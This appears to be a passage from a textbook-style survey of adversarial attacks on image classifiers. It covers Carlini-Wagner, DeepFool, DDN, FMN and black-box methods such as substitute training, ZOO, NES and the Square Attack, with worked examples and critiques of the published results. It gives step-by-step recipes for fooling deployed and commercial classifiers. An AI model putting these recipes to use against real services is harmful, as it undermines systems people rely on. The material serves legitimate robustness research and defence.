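FGSM and PGD fix the size of the perturbation in advance, and JSMA picks its pixels greedily. Carlini and Wagner instead returned to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed in 2013, finding the smallest change that gives an image a chosen wrong label. They kept the outline of the original solution, compared several options for each part, and used the best ones to build three attacks, one each for the L2, L0 and L-infinity distances. Two years later, Rony, Hafemann and colleagues still regarded the L2 version as the most effective white-box attack for that distance (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018).

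### The original attack

The hard part of the problem is the condition on the label. A label stays the same while the image changes and then suddenly jumps, so it gives a gradient method nothing to follow. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* replaces the condition with a penalty. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

c × ‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t),

while keeping every entry of x + δ between 0 and 1. Here ‖δ‖ is the L2 length of the perturbation, and the loss is the cross-entropy for the target class. The constant c sets how much the attacker cares about distance. If it is too large, the best perturbation is close to zero and the label doesn't change. If it is too small, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than it needs.

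The attacker therefore solves the problem for several values of c and keeps the closest image that gets the target label. The paper describes this as a search for the smallest c that works, but c multiplies the distance, so the closest image should come from the largest c that works.

For each value of c, Szegedy and colleagues used box-constrained L-BFGS, which keeps each pixel in its allowed range. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The method would find the smallest perturbation if the loss were convex, but a neural network's loss isn't, so the result is an approximation.

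It still exposed the weakness. On an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel, or an L2 distance of about 1.6, reduced accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of those images. Heavily penalising large weights in a linear classifier raised the distortion needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised its error on unmodified test images from 7.4% to 20%. An average distortion of 0.0065 was enough to make AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, classify a variety of photographs as ostriches.

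### Turning the label into a number

Carlini and Wagner look for a function f that is at most zero exactly when the network gives the target label. The condition C(x + δ) = t then becomes f(x + δ) ≤ 0, and the attacker minimises

D(x, x + δ) + c × f(x + δ).

The constant now multiplies f instead of the distance, so a larger c puts more weight on changing the label.

A linear example shows how this works. Suppose the original class leads the target by 3 logits, and the gradient of this gap has a length of 2. Moving the image a distance d in the best direction then reduces the gap to 3 − 2d, and the decision boundary lies at d = 1.5. If f is the gap, or zero once the target has caught up, and the penalty is the squared L2 distance, the attacker minimises

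d² + c × max(3 − 2d, 0).

Before the boundary, the slope of this sum is 2d − 2c, so the sum falls until d equals c. If c is 1, the search stops at a distance of 1, where the target's logit is still 1 below the highest, so the attack fails. It also fails for any other c below 1.5. For every c of 1.5 or more, the minimum is at the boundary, because f is zero beyond it.

A large c works less well on real networks. On MNIST, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but produced larger perturbations. When c is large, the first steps go in the direction that reduces f fastest, and the search can settle on a poor solution. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance was within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

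### Seven candidates for f

Carlini and Wagner compared seven functions using 1,000 attacks on MNIST. In the table, P is the highest probability of any other class minus the target's probability, Fₜ, and G is the same difference in logits. Softplus(z) is ln(1 + eᶻ), a smooth version of max(z, 0) that equals ln 2 when z is 0. The results are for randomly chosen target classes and use the tanh substitution described below. The average distances cover only successful attacks.

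| Function | As printed | Average L2 distance | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1 − cross-entropy for the target | 4.35 | 100% |
| f₂ | max(P, 0) | 3.22 | 44% |
| f₃ | softplus(P) − ln 2 | 3.47 | 44% |
| f₄ | max(0.5 − Fₜ, 0) | 4.03 | 55% |
| f₅ | −ln(2Fₜ − 2) | 3.58 | 100% |
| f₆ | max(G, 0) | 3.47 | 100% |
| f₇ | softplus(G) − ln 2 | 3.53 | 100% |

Two of the printed formulas don't meet the paper's condition. The first has the wrong sign. It is at most zero when the cross-entropy is at least 1, which means the target's probability is low, so minimising it would push the image away from the target. In the fifth, the logarithm is undefined because a probability is at most 1, so 2Fₜ − 2 can't be positive. The natural correction is −ln(2Fₜ), which is at most zero when Fₜ is at least 0.5. Even then, f₅ would be stricter than necessary, as f₄ is, because with ten classes the target can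 be the most probable class with a probability well below 0.5.

Carlini and Wagner chose f₆, the logit margin, as their objective function. Attacks using f₆ never failed, and the average distance between the original and adversarial inputs was 3.47, which is 20% below the 4.35 for f₁, the cross-entropy function.

The functions that failed most often, f₂ to f₄, all use probabilities, which barely change with the image while the network is confident. Along a straight line from an image to its adversarial version, the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 in tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve that starts almost flat. In a two-class network where the original class leads by 14 logits, the target's probability is about 0.0000008, and it initially rises by only about 0.0000008 per logit as the gap closes.

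The image moves only if c is very large, and the average c for f₄ was a million. As the image approaches the boundary, the curve becomes hundreds of thousands of times steeper, but c stays the same. The distance term then has almost no effect, and the search takes the route that lowers f fastest, however long it is. The logit gap, by contrast, shrinks at a fairly steady rate, so one value of c can suit the whole search.

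Carlini and Wagner apply the same explanation to cross-entropy. They report that the gradient of f₁ averaged 2⁻²⁰, about a millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. One would expect this in an untargeted attack that raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, because that loss is near zero and almost flat at the start, a difficulty Rony and colleagues also describe.

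The explanation fits a targeted attack less well. When another class leads the target by 14 logits, the cross-entropy for the target is about 14 and falls by almost 1 for each logit the gap shrinks, so it is far from flat. The results for f₅ and f₇ also count against the explanation. The repaired f₅ is cross-entropy minus a constant, and f₇ is the same function when there are only two classes. Both came within about 3% of f₆. If the repair to f₅ is right and f₁ only needs its sign reversed, the two differ by a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient, so they should have given similar distances. Something missing from the printed formulas must then have made f₁ worse.

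The experiment is therefore good evidence for using logits instead of probabilities, but weaker evidence against cross-entropy in targeted attacks. Another advantage of the margin is that it stops at zero. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the label has changed, so minimizing it keeps moving the image away from the original. In the linear example with two classes and a c of 10, the minimum is at a distance of about 2.15 with cross-entropy and 1.5 with the margin.

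### Keeping the pixels valid

The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1, and Carlini and Wagner compared three ways to do this. Projected gradient descent clips the image after every step. This can disrupt optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next, because clipping changes the image from which the next step starts. Clipped gradient descent clips the variables only inside f. If a variable has gone far beyond 1, small changes to it then have no effect on f, so the gradient of f with respect to it is zero even if reducing it would help.

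The third method replaces each pixel with a new variable, wᵢ, and sets

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel lies between 0 and 1, and wᵢ can take any value. A completely black original pixel would need a wᵢ of minus infinity, so the attack stretches the range very slightly.

The choice of method mattered less than the choice of function. With f₆ and random targets, the average distance was 3.41 for projection, 3.47 for tanh and 4.11 for clipping inside f. Projection also did slightly better when the target was the hardest class. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless used tanh, which lets them run any standard optimiser without modification.

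The substitution slows changes to dark and bright pixels. A pixel at brightness x changes with its variable at a rate of 2x(1 − x), which is 0.5 for mid-grey but only about 0.02 at a brightness of 0.01. This affects most of an MNIST image, which is mainly black. Carlini and Wagner used the Adam optimiser, which makes up for some of this because it scales each variable's steps by the recent size of its gradients. Ordinary gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer.

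### The L2 attack

Putting these parts together, the L2 attack looks for the w that minimises

‖½(tanh(w) + 1) − x‖² + c × f(½(tanh(w) + 1)),

where f(x′) = max( highest other logit − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The attack works as follows:

1. Choose a target class and a starting value for c.
2. Run Adam on w to minimise the sum.
3. If the attack succeeded, try a smaller c; if it failed, try a larger one. Repeat the optimisation for each new value and keep the closest successful image.
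4. Repeat from random points near the original image, to reduce the chance of ending at a poor local minimum. These points come from a ball around the original whose radius is the smallest successful distance so far.
5. Round every pixel to a valid brightness level.

In the comparison of the seven functions, each attack tried 20 values of c and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each value. Most of these steps were a precaution, since Adam usually came within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000. Carlini's (2016) published code lets the user change these and other settings to make the attack faster but less thorough. It requires a version of the network without the softmax layer, so that the attack can work on the logits.

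Rounding pixel values to the nearest brightness level can erase a very small perturbation. The levels are 1/255 apart, so rounding cancels any change smaller than half of that, or about 0.002. On ImageNet, the attack's average L2 distance for an untargeted error was 0.32. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values in an image, this is a change of 0.0006 to each, and rounding would cancel all of it. When rounding weakens the attack, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time among the permitted levels until it works again. This search never failed in their tests. Earlier papers had mostly ignored the issue, which mattered less because their perturbations were larger. FGSM with an epsilon of 0.1 moves a pixel by about 25 levels.

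The number κ (kappa) sets the margin by which the target's logit must exceed the largest other logit. The function f keeps falling until the target reaches that margin, so when κ is 0, it stops falling as soon as the two logits are equal. In the linear example, setting κ to 5 means the gap has to go from 3 to −5. This happens at a distance of 4 instead of 1.5, and c must be at least 4 for the search to get there.

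Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they want the smallest perturbation. A larger κ helps an adversarial example fool a different network too, since an image that barely crosses one network's boundary may not cross another's. To test this, they trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them. The share of adversarial images that also fooled the other network rose steadily with κ and reached almost 100% at a κ of about 20. A network protected by defensive distillation, a training method intended to resist such attacks, required a κ of 40.

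These values don't carry over from one network to another. Multiplying all the logits in the linear example by 10 changes no labels and leaves the boundary at 1.5. But the gap is now 30 and its gradient has a length of 20, so a κ of 5 moves the image only to 1.75, and the smallest c that works falls from 1.5 to 0.15.

### The L0 attack

L0 has no useful gradient, so Carlini and Wagner minimise it indirectly, by running the L2 attack many times on a shrinking set of pixels. At first, the L2 attack may change any pixel. Once it finds an adversarial image, the L0 attack multiplies each pixel's change by the derivative of f with respect to that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributed. It restores the pixel that contributed least, excludes it from later rounds, and runs the L2 attack again. When the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial image, the L0 attack returns the last one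 found.

The derivative can change which pixel the attack drops. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.1 and has a derivative of size 4, while another has changed by 0.6 and has a derivative of size 0.5. The first contributes 0.4 and the second 0.3, so the attack drops the second, although it changed six times as much. Carlini and Wagner also tried dropping the pixel with the smallest change, but the final images then had 1.5 times as many altered pixels.

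Each round starts with c at a low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds or c passes a limit, such as 10¹⁰. To save time, the search begins from the previous round's solution, which usually needs only a small adjustment when one fewer pixel can be changed.

JSMA works in the opposite direction, starting with no altered pixels and adding two at a time. It chooses them before it has an adversarial image, using derivatives at an image that may still be far from the decision boundary. The L0 attack instead drops pixels based on their contribution to a perturbation that already works. It also avoids the search over pairs that made JSMA impractical on ImageNet, and was the first published L0 attack to cause targeted errors there. But it can't restore a pixel once it has dropped it. The attack stops when it can't drop the next pixel and still succeed, though a different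 set of pixels might be smaller.

### The L-infinity attack

For L-infinity, gradient descent works badly on the obvious objective, the largest change plus c × f, because only the pixel with the largest change affects the distance term. Suppose two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49. The distance term reduces the first change and ignores the second, which f may push up to 0.51. The next step then does the opposite, and the search goes back and forth without reducing both.

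Carlini and Wagner replace the largest change with a penalty on every change above a threshold, τ:

c × f(x + δ) + Σᵢ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0).

If τ is 0.4, the penalty applies to both pixels in the example, and their changes shrink together. (The printed formula omits the absolute value, so as written it would not penalize darkening a pixel.) τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack finds an adversarial image in which every change is below τ, it multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that image. It stops when it can't find such an image. As in the L0 attack, c starts low and doubles until the attack succeeds.

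Lowering the threshold from 1 to about 0.17 takes 17 reductions, each with its own optimisation. PGD would need only one run if the attacker already knew the right epsilon.

### DeepFool

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already described a way to find a nearby boundary with much less computation. A linear classifier requires no search, because the shortest path to the boundary is straight along the gradient of the gap between two classes. The length of that path is the gap divided by the length of the gradient. In the linear example, one calculation gives 3/2 = 1.5.

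With more than two classes, DeepFool computes this distance for every wrong class and moves towards the nearest boundary, which may not belong to the class with the second-highest score. For example, if one class is 3 logits behind and its gap has a gradient of length 2, its boundary is at a distance of 1.5. If another class is only 2 logits behind but its gap has a gradient of length 1, its boundary is further away, at a distance of 2.

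A neural network isn't linear, so the first step usually misses the boundary. DeepFool then treats the network as linear around the new point and repeats the calculation until the label changes. For two classes, this is a version of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. Suppose the gap at distance d is 3 − 2d + 0.25d², which reaches zero at d = 2. The first step reaches d = 1.5, the second 1.95 and the third 1.9994. The steps get very close to the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total perturbation by 1.02, which moves the image to d = 2.04, past the boundary.

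On the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, and its perturbations were slightly smaller than those from L-BFGS. On a convolutional MNIST network, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 20% of the length of the image vector, compared with 25% for L-BFGS, and each took about a tenth of a second to compute instead of more than four seconds.

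DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the closest boundary, and it doesn't refine a solution after the label changes. If the gap in the example were 3 − 2d − d², the boundary would be at 1, but the first step would still go to 1.5. DeepFool would stop there, with a perturbation at least 50% larger than necessary. It is also untargeted, since it picks whichever wrong class looks nearest.

DeepFool can measure distance in other ways. Under L-infinity, it moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the sign of that pixel's derivative, as FGSM does. DeepFool calculates this amount by dividing the gap by the sum of the absolute derivatives, whereas an attacker using FGSM has to choose epsilon.

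### Searching without the constant c

The Carlini and Wagner L2 attack is slow mainly because it has to find a good c for every image. When Rony and colleagues ran it on MNIST, the best values ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of about 65,000. They were often larger for networks trained on adversarial examples than for ordinary networks. If the attacker can run only a few steps, most of them may use values of c that are far from the right one.

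Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), does away with c. It treats the perturbation's direction and its length separately. At each step:

1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy and scale it to a fixed length, which shrinks over the course of the attack.
2. Add it to the perturbation, which changes the perturbation's direction.
3. Reduce the permitted length by 5% if the current image is adversarial, and increase it by 5% if it isn't.
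4. Stretch or shrink the perturbation to exactly that length, then clip the pixels and round them to valid levels.

Because the gradient is scaled, only its direction matters, and the flat start of the cross-entropy is not a problem. The attack lengthens or shortens the perturbation depending on the label the network assigns, so it does not have to balance the loss against the distance.

In the linear example, where the boundary is at 1.5, the length starts at 1 and passes the boundary on the ninth step, at 1.55. It then alternates between the two sides. One reduction and one increase multiply the length by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful image is slightly closer to the boundary than the last, and by step 35 the length is 1.502. This assumes that the direction is right from the start, whereas on a real network the attack has to improve the direction and the length together.

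On an undefended MNIST network, 100 steps of DDN gave an average L2 distance of 1.456. The full Carlini and Wagner attack reached 1.396, about 4% less, but computed 54,007 gradients per image. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, even 100 steps of DDN gave a smaller average distance than the full attack, though DDN failed on 0.4% of the ImageNet images.

Even when cut to 100 steps, the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeds less often than DDN. When the target was the hardest class for each MNIST image, the shortened attack succeeded 31.7% of the time with one fixed c and 69.9% with a short search over c, while DDN succeeded every time. Rony and colleagues tuned the shortened attack separately for each dataset but kept DDN's settings fixed, so the comparison, if anything, favoured the Carlini and Wagner attack. Because DDN needs less computation, it is also practical for generating adversarial examples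 during training as a defence.

DDN works only for L2. It always stretches the perturbation to the full permitted length, which works poorly for other distances, especially those that count changed pixels or favour changing only a few. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) removes this restriction with the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which shrinks a perturbation that exceeds the limit but leaves a smaller one unchanged. For L0, it keeps only the largest changes, as many as the limit allows. FMN also works for L-infinity, L2 and L1, the sum of the absolute changes.

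FMN also replaces DDN's cross-entropy with the difference between logits, and it estimates the first limit instead of starting from a fixed value. Like DeepFool, it divides the gap by the size of the gradient, which gives 1.5 in the linear example. For L-infinity, it divides by the sum of the absolute derivatives, so a gap of 3 and a sum of 40 give a limit of 0.075. Once FMN has found an adversarial image, it lowers and raises the limit as DDN does, but by smaller and smaller percentages, so the swings around the boundary shrink toward zero. Each time FMN lowers the limit, the new limit is no higher than the smallest successful distance so far.

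Pintor and colleagues counted how many times each attack had to run the network to come within 10% of the result it reached after 1,000 runs. For untargeted L2 attacks on an undefended MNIST network, Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 110 runs, DDN 12 and FMN 16. On a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks, these counts rose to 799, 136 and 94. The measure compares each attack only with its own final result, so an attack that quickly settles on a poor solution would also look fast.

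They write that FMN rarely needs more than 100 steps, but it needed more in 13 of their 56 tests, mostly on MNIST networks trained to resist attack. Its perturbations were clearly smaller than those of its rivals for L1, and about the same size for L2 and L-infinity. The L2 comparison with DDN depends on tuning. On the undefended MNIST network, FMN's median distance was 1.41 against DDN's 1.46 when each attack could use its best settings for each image. When each attack used the same settings for all images, DDN's median distance was smaller, at 1.47 against FMN's 1.61.

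Some attacks gain so little from extra steps that an evaluator can stop them early. In 2026, Scionis and colleagues built ensembles of minimum-norm attacks and divided a fixed number of passes through the network among the attacks in each ensemble. Their procedure gave some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 passes, because running them longer rarely reduced the perturbation. It gave the remaining passes to attacks that were still improving.

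## Attacking a neural network without its gradients

FGSM, PGD, JSMA and the Carlini and Wagner attacks all need derivatives of the network, which an attacker can't compute without its weights. A company that offers a classifier over the internet keeps the weights on its servers. Customers submit an input and may receive scores for every class, scores for the top few classes, or just one label. With labels alone, an attacker can train a substitute network and attack that, or trace the target's decision boundary. If the service also returns scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient.

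### Training a substitute

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained neural networks to imitate a target, much as Sethi and Kantardzic later did with linear surrogates. The target itself labels the training data, so the attacker mainly has to decide which inputs to submit. Random noise was a poor choice, because substitutes trained on it failed to learn. The method instead starts with a few realistic inputs and extends them:

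1. Collect a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and choose a type of network that suits the task.
2. Submit the new images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on all the labelled images.
4. For each image, compute the derivatives of the substitute's output for the class that the target chose. Move every pixel by λ in the direction of its derivative's sign, and add the result to the set as a new image.
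5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few rounds.

Papernot and colleagues call step 4 Jacobian-based dataset augmentation because the derivatives come from the substitute's Jacobian, the same table that JSMA uses. If λ is 0.1, a pixel at 0.4 moves to 0.5 or 0.3. Each round doubles the number of images, so 100 become 800 after three rounds and 6,400 after six. The attacker uses all the queries to train the substitute, then runs FGSM on it and submits the altered images to the target.

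When λ is positive, step 4 produces images that the substitute classifies more confidently. Substitutes learned better when λ switched between positive and negative every few rounds. After nine rounds, this raised one substitute's agreement with its target on test images from 78% to 89%. Papernot and colleagues suggest that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of the valid range, where clipping cancels the change. It may matter as much that negative steps move images towards the decision boundary, the part of the target that the substitute most needs to copy.

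They tested the method on MetaMind, Amazon and Google, three commercial services that automatically trained classifiers on customers' data. They uploaded MNIST to each service and attacked the resulting model through its public interface, without knowing its parameters. The target models were therefore made for the experiment, and no company relied on them. MetaMind's model was 94.97% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 MNIST test images was only 81.2% accurate, but MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the images altered using it at an epsilon of 0.3. A substitute that started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad was 67% accurate and led to a misclassification rate of 78.72%.

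For Amazon and Google, the attackers trained both neural networks and logistic regression models as substitutes. The table gives the misclassification rates at the same epsilon. In the middle row, λ changed sign periodically, and the later rounds saved queries by extending only a random selection of the images.

| Queries to train the substitute | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
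|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Logistic regression did well against Amazon with only 800 queries, probably because Amazon's model was, according to the company's documentation, a form of logistic regression. All these rates include images that the services would have misclassified anyway, about 8% for Amazon and Google and 5% for MetaMind. The perturbations are plainly visible at this epsilon.

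### Why adversarial examples transfer

A linear classifier shows how an attack on the wrong model can still work. In the earlier example with 784 weights of magnitude 0.05, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.25 lowered the score by 9.8. If the attacker takes the signs from a substitute, and they match the target's signs on a share q of the pixels, the score falls by

(2q − 1) × 9.8.

With 75% agreement, the score falls by 4.9, enough to overturn the example's original score of 4. With 60% agreement, it falls by 1.96, which is not enough but is still over five times the typical effect of random noise of the same size. The substitute's gradient therefore only has to be roughly right, and a larger epsilon can make up for a poor match.

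Papernot and colleagues checked whether real networks agree in this way. For each pixel, they counted how often the derivative was positive in both the substitute and the target, and compared this with the count expected from unrelated networks. The discrepancy, measured by a chi-square statistic, was at least 61,403 for every substitute, compared with 596 for random signs. Agreement was strongest in the middle of the image, where the digits are. The gradients are therefore related, but the statistic is a poor guide to how well examples transfer, since the substitute with the best transfer rate had the lowest value.

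They also conclude that the substitute's architecture matters little, but their figures only partly support this. At an epsilon of 0.4, 75.7% of examples transferred from a substitute with the target's own architecture, compared with 43.5% to 66.0% from eight others. The three substitutes with the lowest rates had no convolutional layers, which detect the same local patterns across the whole image. With larger perturbations, the differences mostly disappeared.

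Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a particular wrong class, because both networks must then make the same mistake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, trained CIFAR-10 substitutes with the same architecture as the target and attacked them with Carlini and Wagner's L2 method. The target misclassified 25.3% of the resulting examples, but assigned the attacker's chosen class to only 5.3%. Transfer can also fail if the target has been trained to resist large perturbations. When Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.3, it misclassified only 1.31% of the examples made on the substitute at that epsilon.

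### How comparisons can flatter an attack

Researchers have proposed many ways to improve transfer, but often tested them under different conditions. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred of these attacks under common settings in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50, a convolutional network, as the substitute, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an epsilon of 16/255. The table shows how often some of the untargeted attacks fooled the substitute and three other networks. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, while a vision transformer divides the image into patches and learns how they relate.

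| Attack | ResNet-50 (the substitute) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% | 40.0% |
| Basic iterative method | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% | 39.7% |
| Iterative method with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% | 40.6% |
| Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) | 99.6% | 70.8% | 31.9% | 41.9% |
| Maximin expected flatness (MEF) | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% | 47.6% |
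| Operator perturbation (OPS) | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% | 60.9% |

As earlier work had found, the basic iterative method transfers worse than a single FGSM step, although it fools the substitute almost every time. The later methods are designed to fit the perturbation less closely to one network. VMI-FGSM adjusts each gradient using the gradients at nearby points, MEF searches for a region where the loss stays high in every direction, and OPS applies random transformations and perturbations before computing the gradient. Attacking several substitutes at once also helps. Using four convolutional networks raised the momentum method's success rate on the vision transformer from 14.5% to 32.2%.

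Newer methods aren't always better. AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM fooled the 13 test networks 36.3% and 39.9% of the time on average, while the older VMI-FGSM fooled them 52.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, in which researchers leave out strong earlier methods or compare attacks of different kinds. Several papers compared methods that transform the input with methods that only adjust the gradient, although an attacker can use both together. Some papers also tested images with unrounded pixel values, which an attacker couldn't save as an ordinary image file. An attack that averages many gradients at each step may succeed because of the extra computation, so Wang and colleagues ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use.

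Their own averages have a similar problem because they include the substitute itself, ResNet-50. Excluding it widens the gap between FGSM and the basic iterative method from 2.6 points (30.3% and 27.7%) to 7 points (28.7% and 21.7%). Their success rate also counts every altered image that a network misclassifies, even if the network misclassified the original too. The adversarially trained network's rate is about 40% under the weakest attacks and barely changes under somewhat stronger ones, so much of it may be ordinary error.

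A network's ordinary errors seldom match a class chosen in advance, which makes the targeted results easier to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' targeted tests, 24 of the 25 attacks got the adversarially trained network to choose the target class at most 0.3% of the time. The other attack, OPS, succeeded 45.2% of the time.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who receives scores can measure a derivative directly. They raise one pixel value by a small amount, h, submit the image, then lower the same value by h and submit it again. If f is the quantity the attacker wants to change and eᵢ stands for a change to value i alone, the derivative is approximately

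( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h.

Inception v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 values in total. At two queries per value, estimating one full gradient requires 536,406 queries. If each query takes 20 milliseconds, that is about three hours, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to run the Carlini and Wagner L2 attack on a black box, an approach they named zeroth order optimization, or ZOO. The original attack works on logits, which a service rarely reveals, but their differences can be recovered from the probabilities:

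ln Fᵢ − ln Fⱼ = Zᵢ − Zⱼ.

The difference between two classes' log probabilities equals the difference between their logits, because the logarithm cancels the exponential in softmax and softmax divides both by the same total. The attacker can therefore use the same logit margin as Carlini and Wagner, provided the service reports the probabilities precisely enough.

To save queries, ZOO estimates the derivatives of only 128 randomly chosen values in each round and changes those values immediately. On Inception v3, Chen and colleagues also had the attack search for a coarse perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels, which it enlarged to fit the image, so it had only 3,072 values to adjust. The attack fooled the network on 88.9% of 150 images within 1,500 rounds. That many rounds require 192,000 derivatives, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than estimating one full gradient of the image would take. The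 perturbations had an average L2 distance of 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37.

Targeted attacks need many more queries. Chen and colleagues started with a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed, and tried to make the network classify it as a grand piano. They gradually refined the grid to 128 by 128 and concentrated on the areas that had changed most. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

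Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once. Their method, natural evolution strategies (NES), adds random noise, u, to the image for one query and subtracts it for the next. The difference gives the slope along u. Averaging over n random directions gives the estimate

( 1 / 2nσ ) × Σ ( P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ) ) × uᵢ,

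where P is the target class's probability and σ sets the size of the noise.

Suppose the true gradient is (3, 1). The slope along (1, 1) is 4, which contributes (4, 4) to the average, and the slope along (1, −1) is 2, which contributes (2, −2). The average is (3, 1), which matches the true gradient. The estimate is noisy when there are far fewer directions than pixels. But the attack passes it to PGD, which uses only the signs, and the attack can still work when many of them are wrong, as it can with a substitute.

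Ilyas and colleagues tested this attack on 1,000 ImageNet images with randomly chosen target classes and an epsilon of 0.05. It made Inception v3 choose the target class for 99.2% of them, with a median of 11,550 queries. The pixel-by-pixel method needs about 46 times as many queries to estimate one full gradient.

Some services report scores only for the top few classes, which usually don't include the target class. The attacker can then start from a real image of the target class and gradually blend in the original image, using NES steps to keep the target class in the list. When the network returned only its top label and that label's score, this worked for 93.6% of the images, with a median of 49,624 queries. Ilyas and colleagues also made a targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of labels with scores that weren't probabilities.

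### Random search

An attacker can also skip the gradient and simply try changes at random, keeping those that help. SimBA adds a small fixed pattern to the image, or subtracts it if adding doesn't help, and then moves on to another pattern. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, introduced, makes larger changes. For an L-infinity limit of epsilon, it works as follows:

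1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour by epsilon at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, change the whole square by either +epsilon or −epsilon from the original image.
3. Query the network. Keep the change if the correct class's lead over the next class has shrunk, and otherwise discard it.
4. Repeat with new squares, which become smaller over the course of the attack, until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

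On a 299 by 299 image with a limit of 10,000 queries, the squares start 67 pixels wide and end 4 pixels wide. Squares suit convolutional networks because a convolutional filter adds up neighbouring pixels, so a compact block of equal changes can shift the filter's output more than the same number of scattered changes. In tests on ResNet-50, the attack needed 73 queries on average with squares and 339 when it changed the same number of pixels at random positions.

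Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with an epsilon of 0.05. The Square Attack averaged 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16, and failed on at most 0.3% of the images. SignHunter, the closest competitor, averaged 471, 129 and 95. These averages are far below the 11,550 for NES partly because any error counted as a success. On VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. The low counts therefore reflect the fragility of undefended networks as much as the quality of the search.

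Average query counts, like average distances, can mislead when attacks fail at different rates. For L2 attacks on Inception v3, SimBA averaged 651 queries and the Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and the Square Attack on only 7.1%. The Square Attack's average included hard images on which SimBA had failed. On images where every attack in the comparison succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and the Square Attack 352.

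Newer attacks still use these methods as components. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses NES, SimBA and the Square Attack, among others, to steer an image generator. Other attacks combine queries with a substitute model. One of them, LeBA, continually updates its substitute with the target's outputs, according to *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (2026).

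A service could interfere with all of these attacks by making its scores less informative. The defence in *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies the logits by a random factor. A positive factor leaves the label unchanged but makes scores from different queries harder to compare. A change that reduces the correct class's lead from 3.00 to 2.99 is hard to detect if the factor varies by 10% from one query to the next. This kind of defence has no effect on attacks that do not use the scores.

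### Following the boundary with labels alone

Labels are harder to use than probabilities because they change only at the boundary. Ilyas and colleagues added random noise to many copies of an image and counted how many the network still assigned to the target class. They used this count in place of the missing probability, but each count required many queries. With an epsilon of 0.05, the attack reached the target class for 90 of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries.

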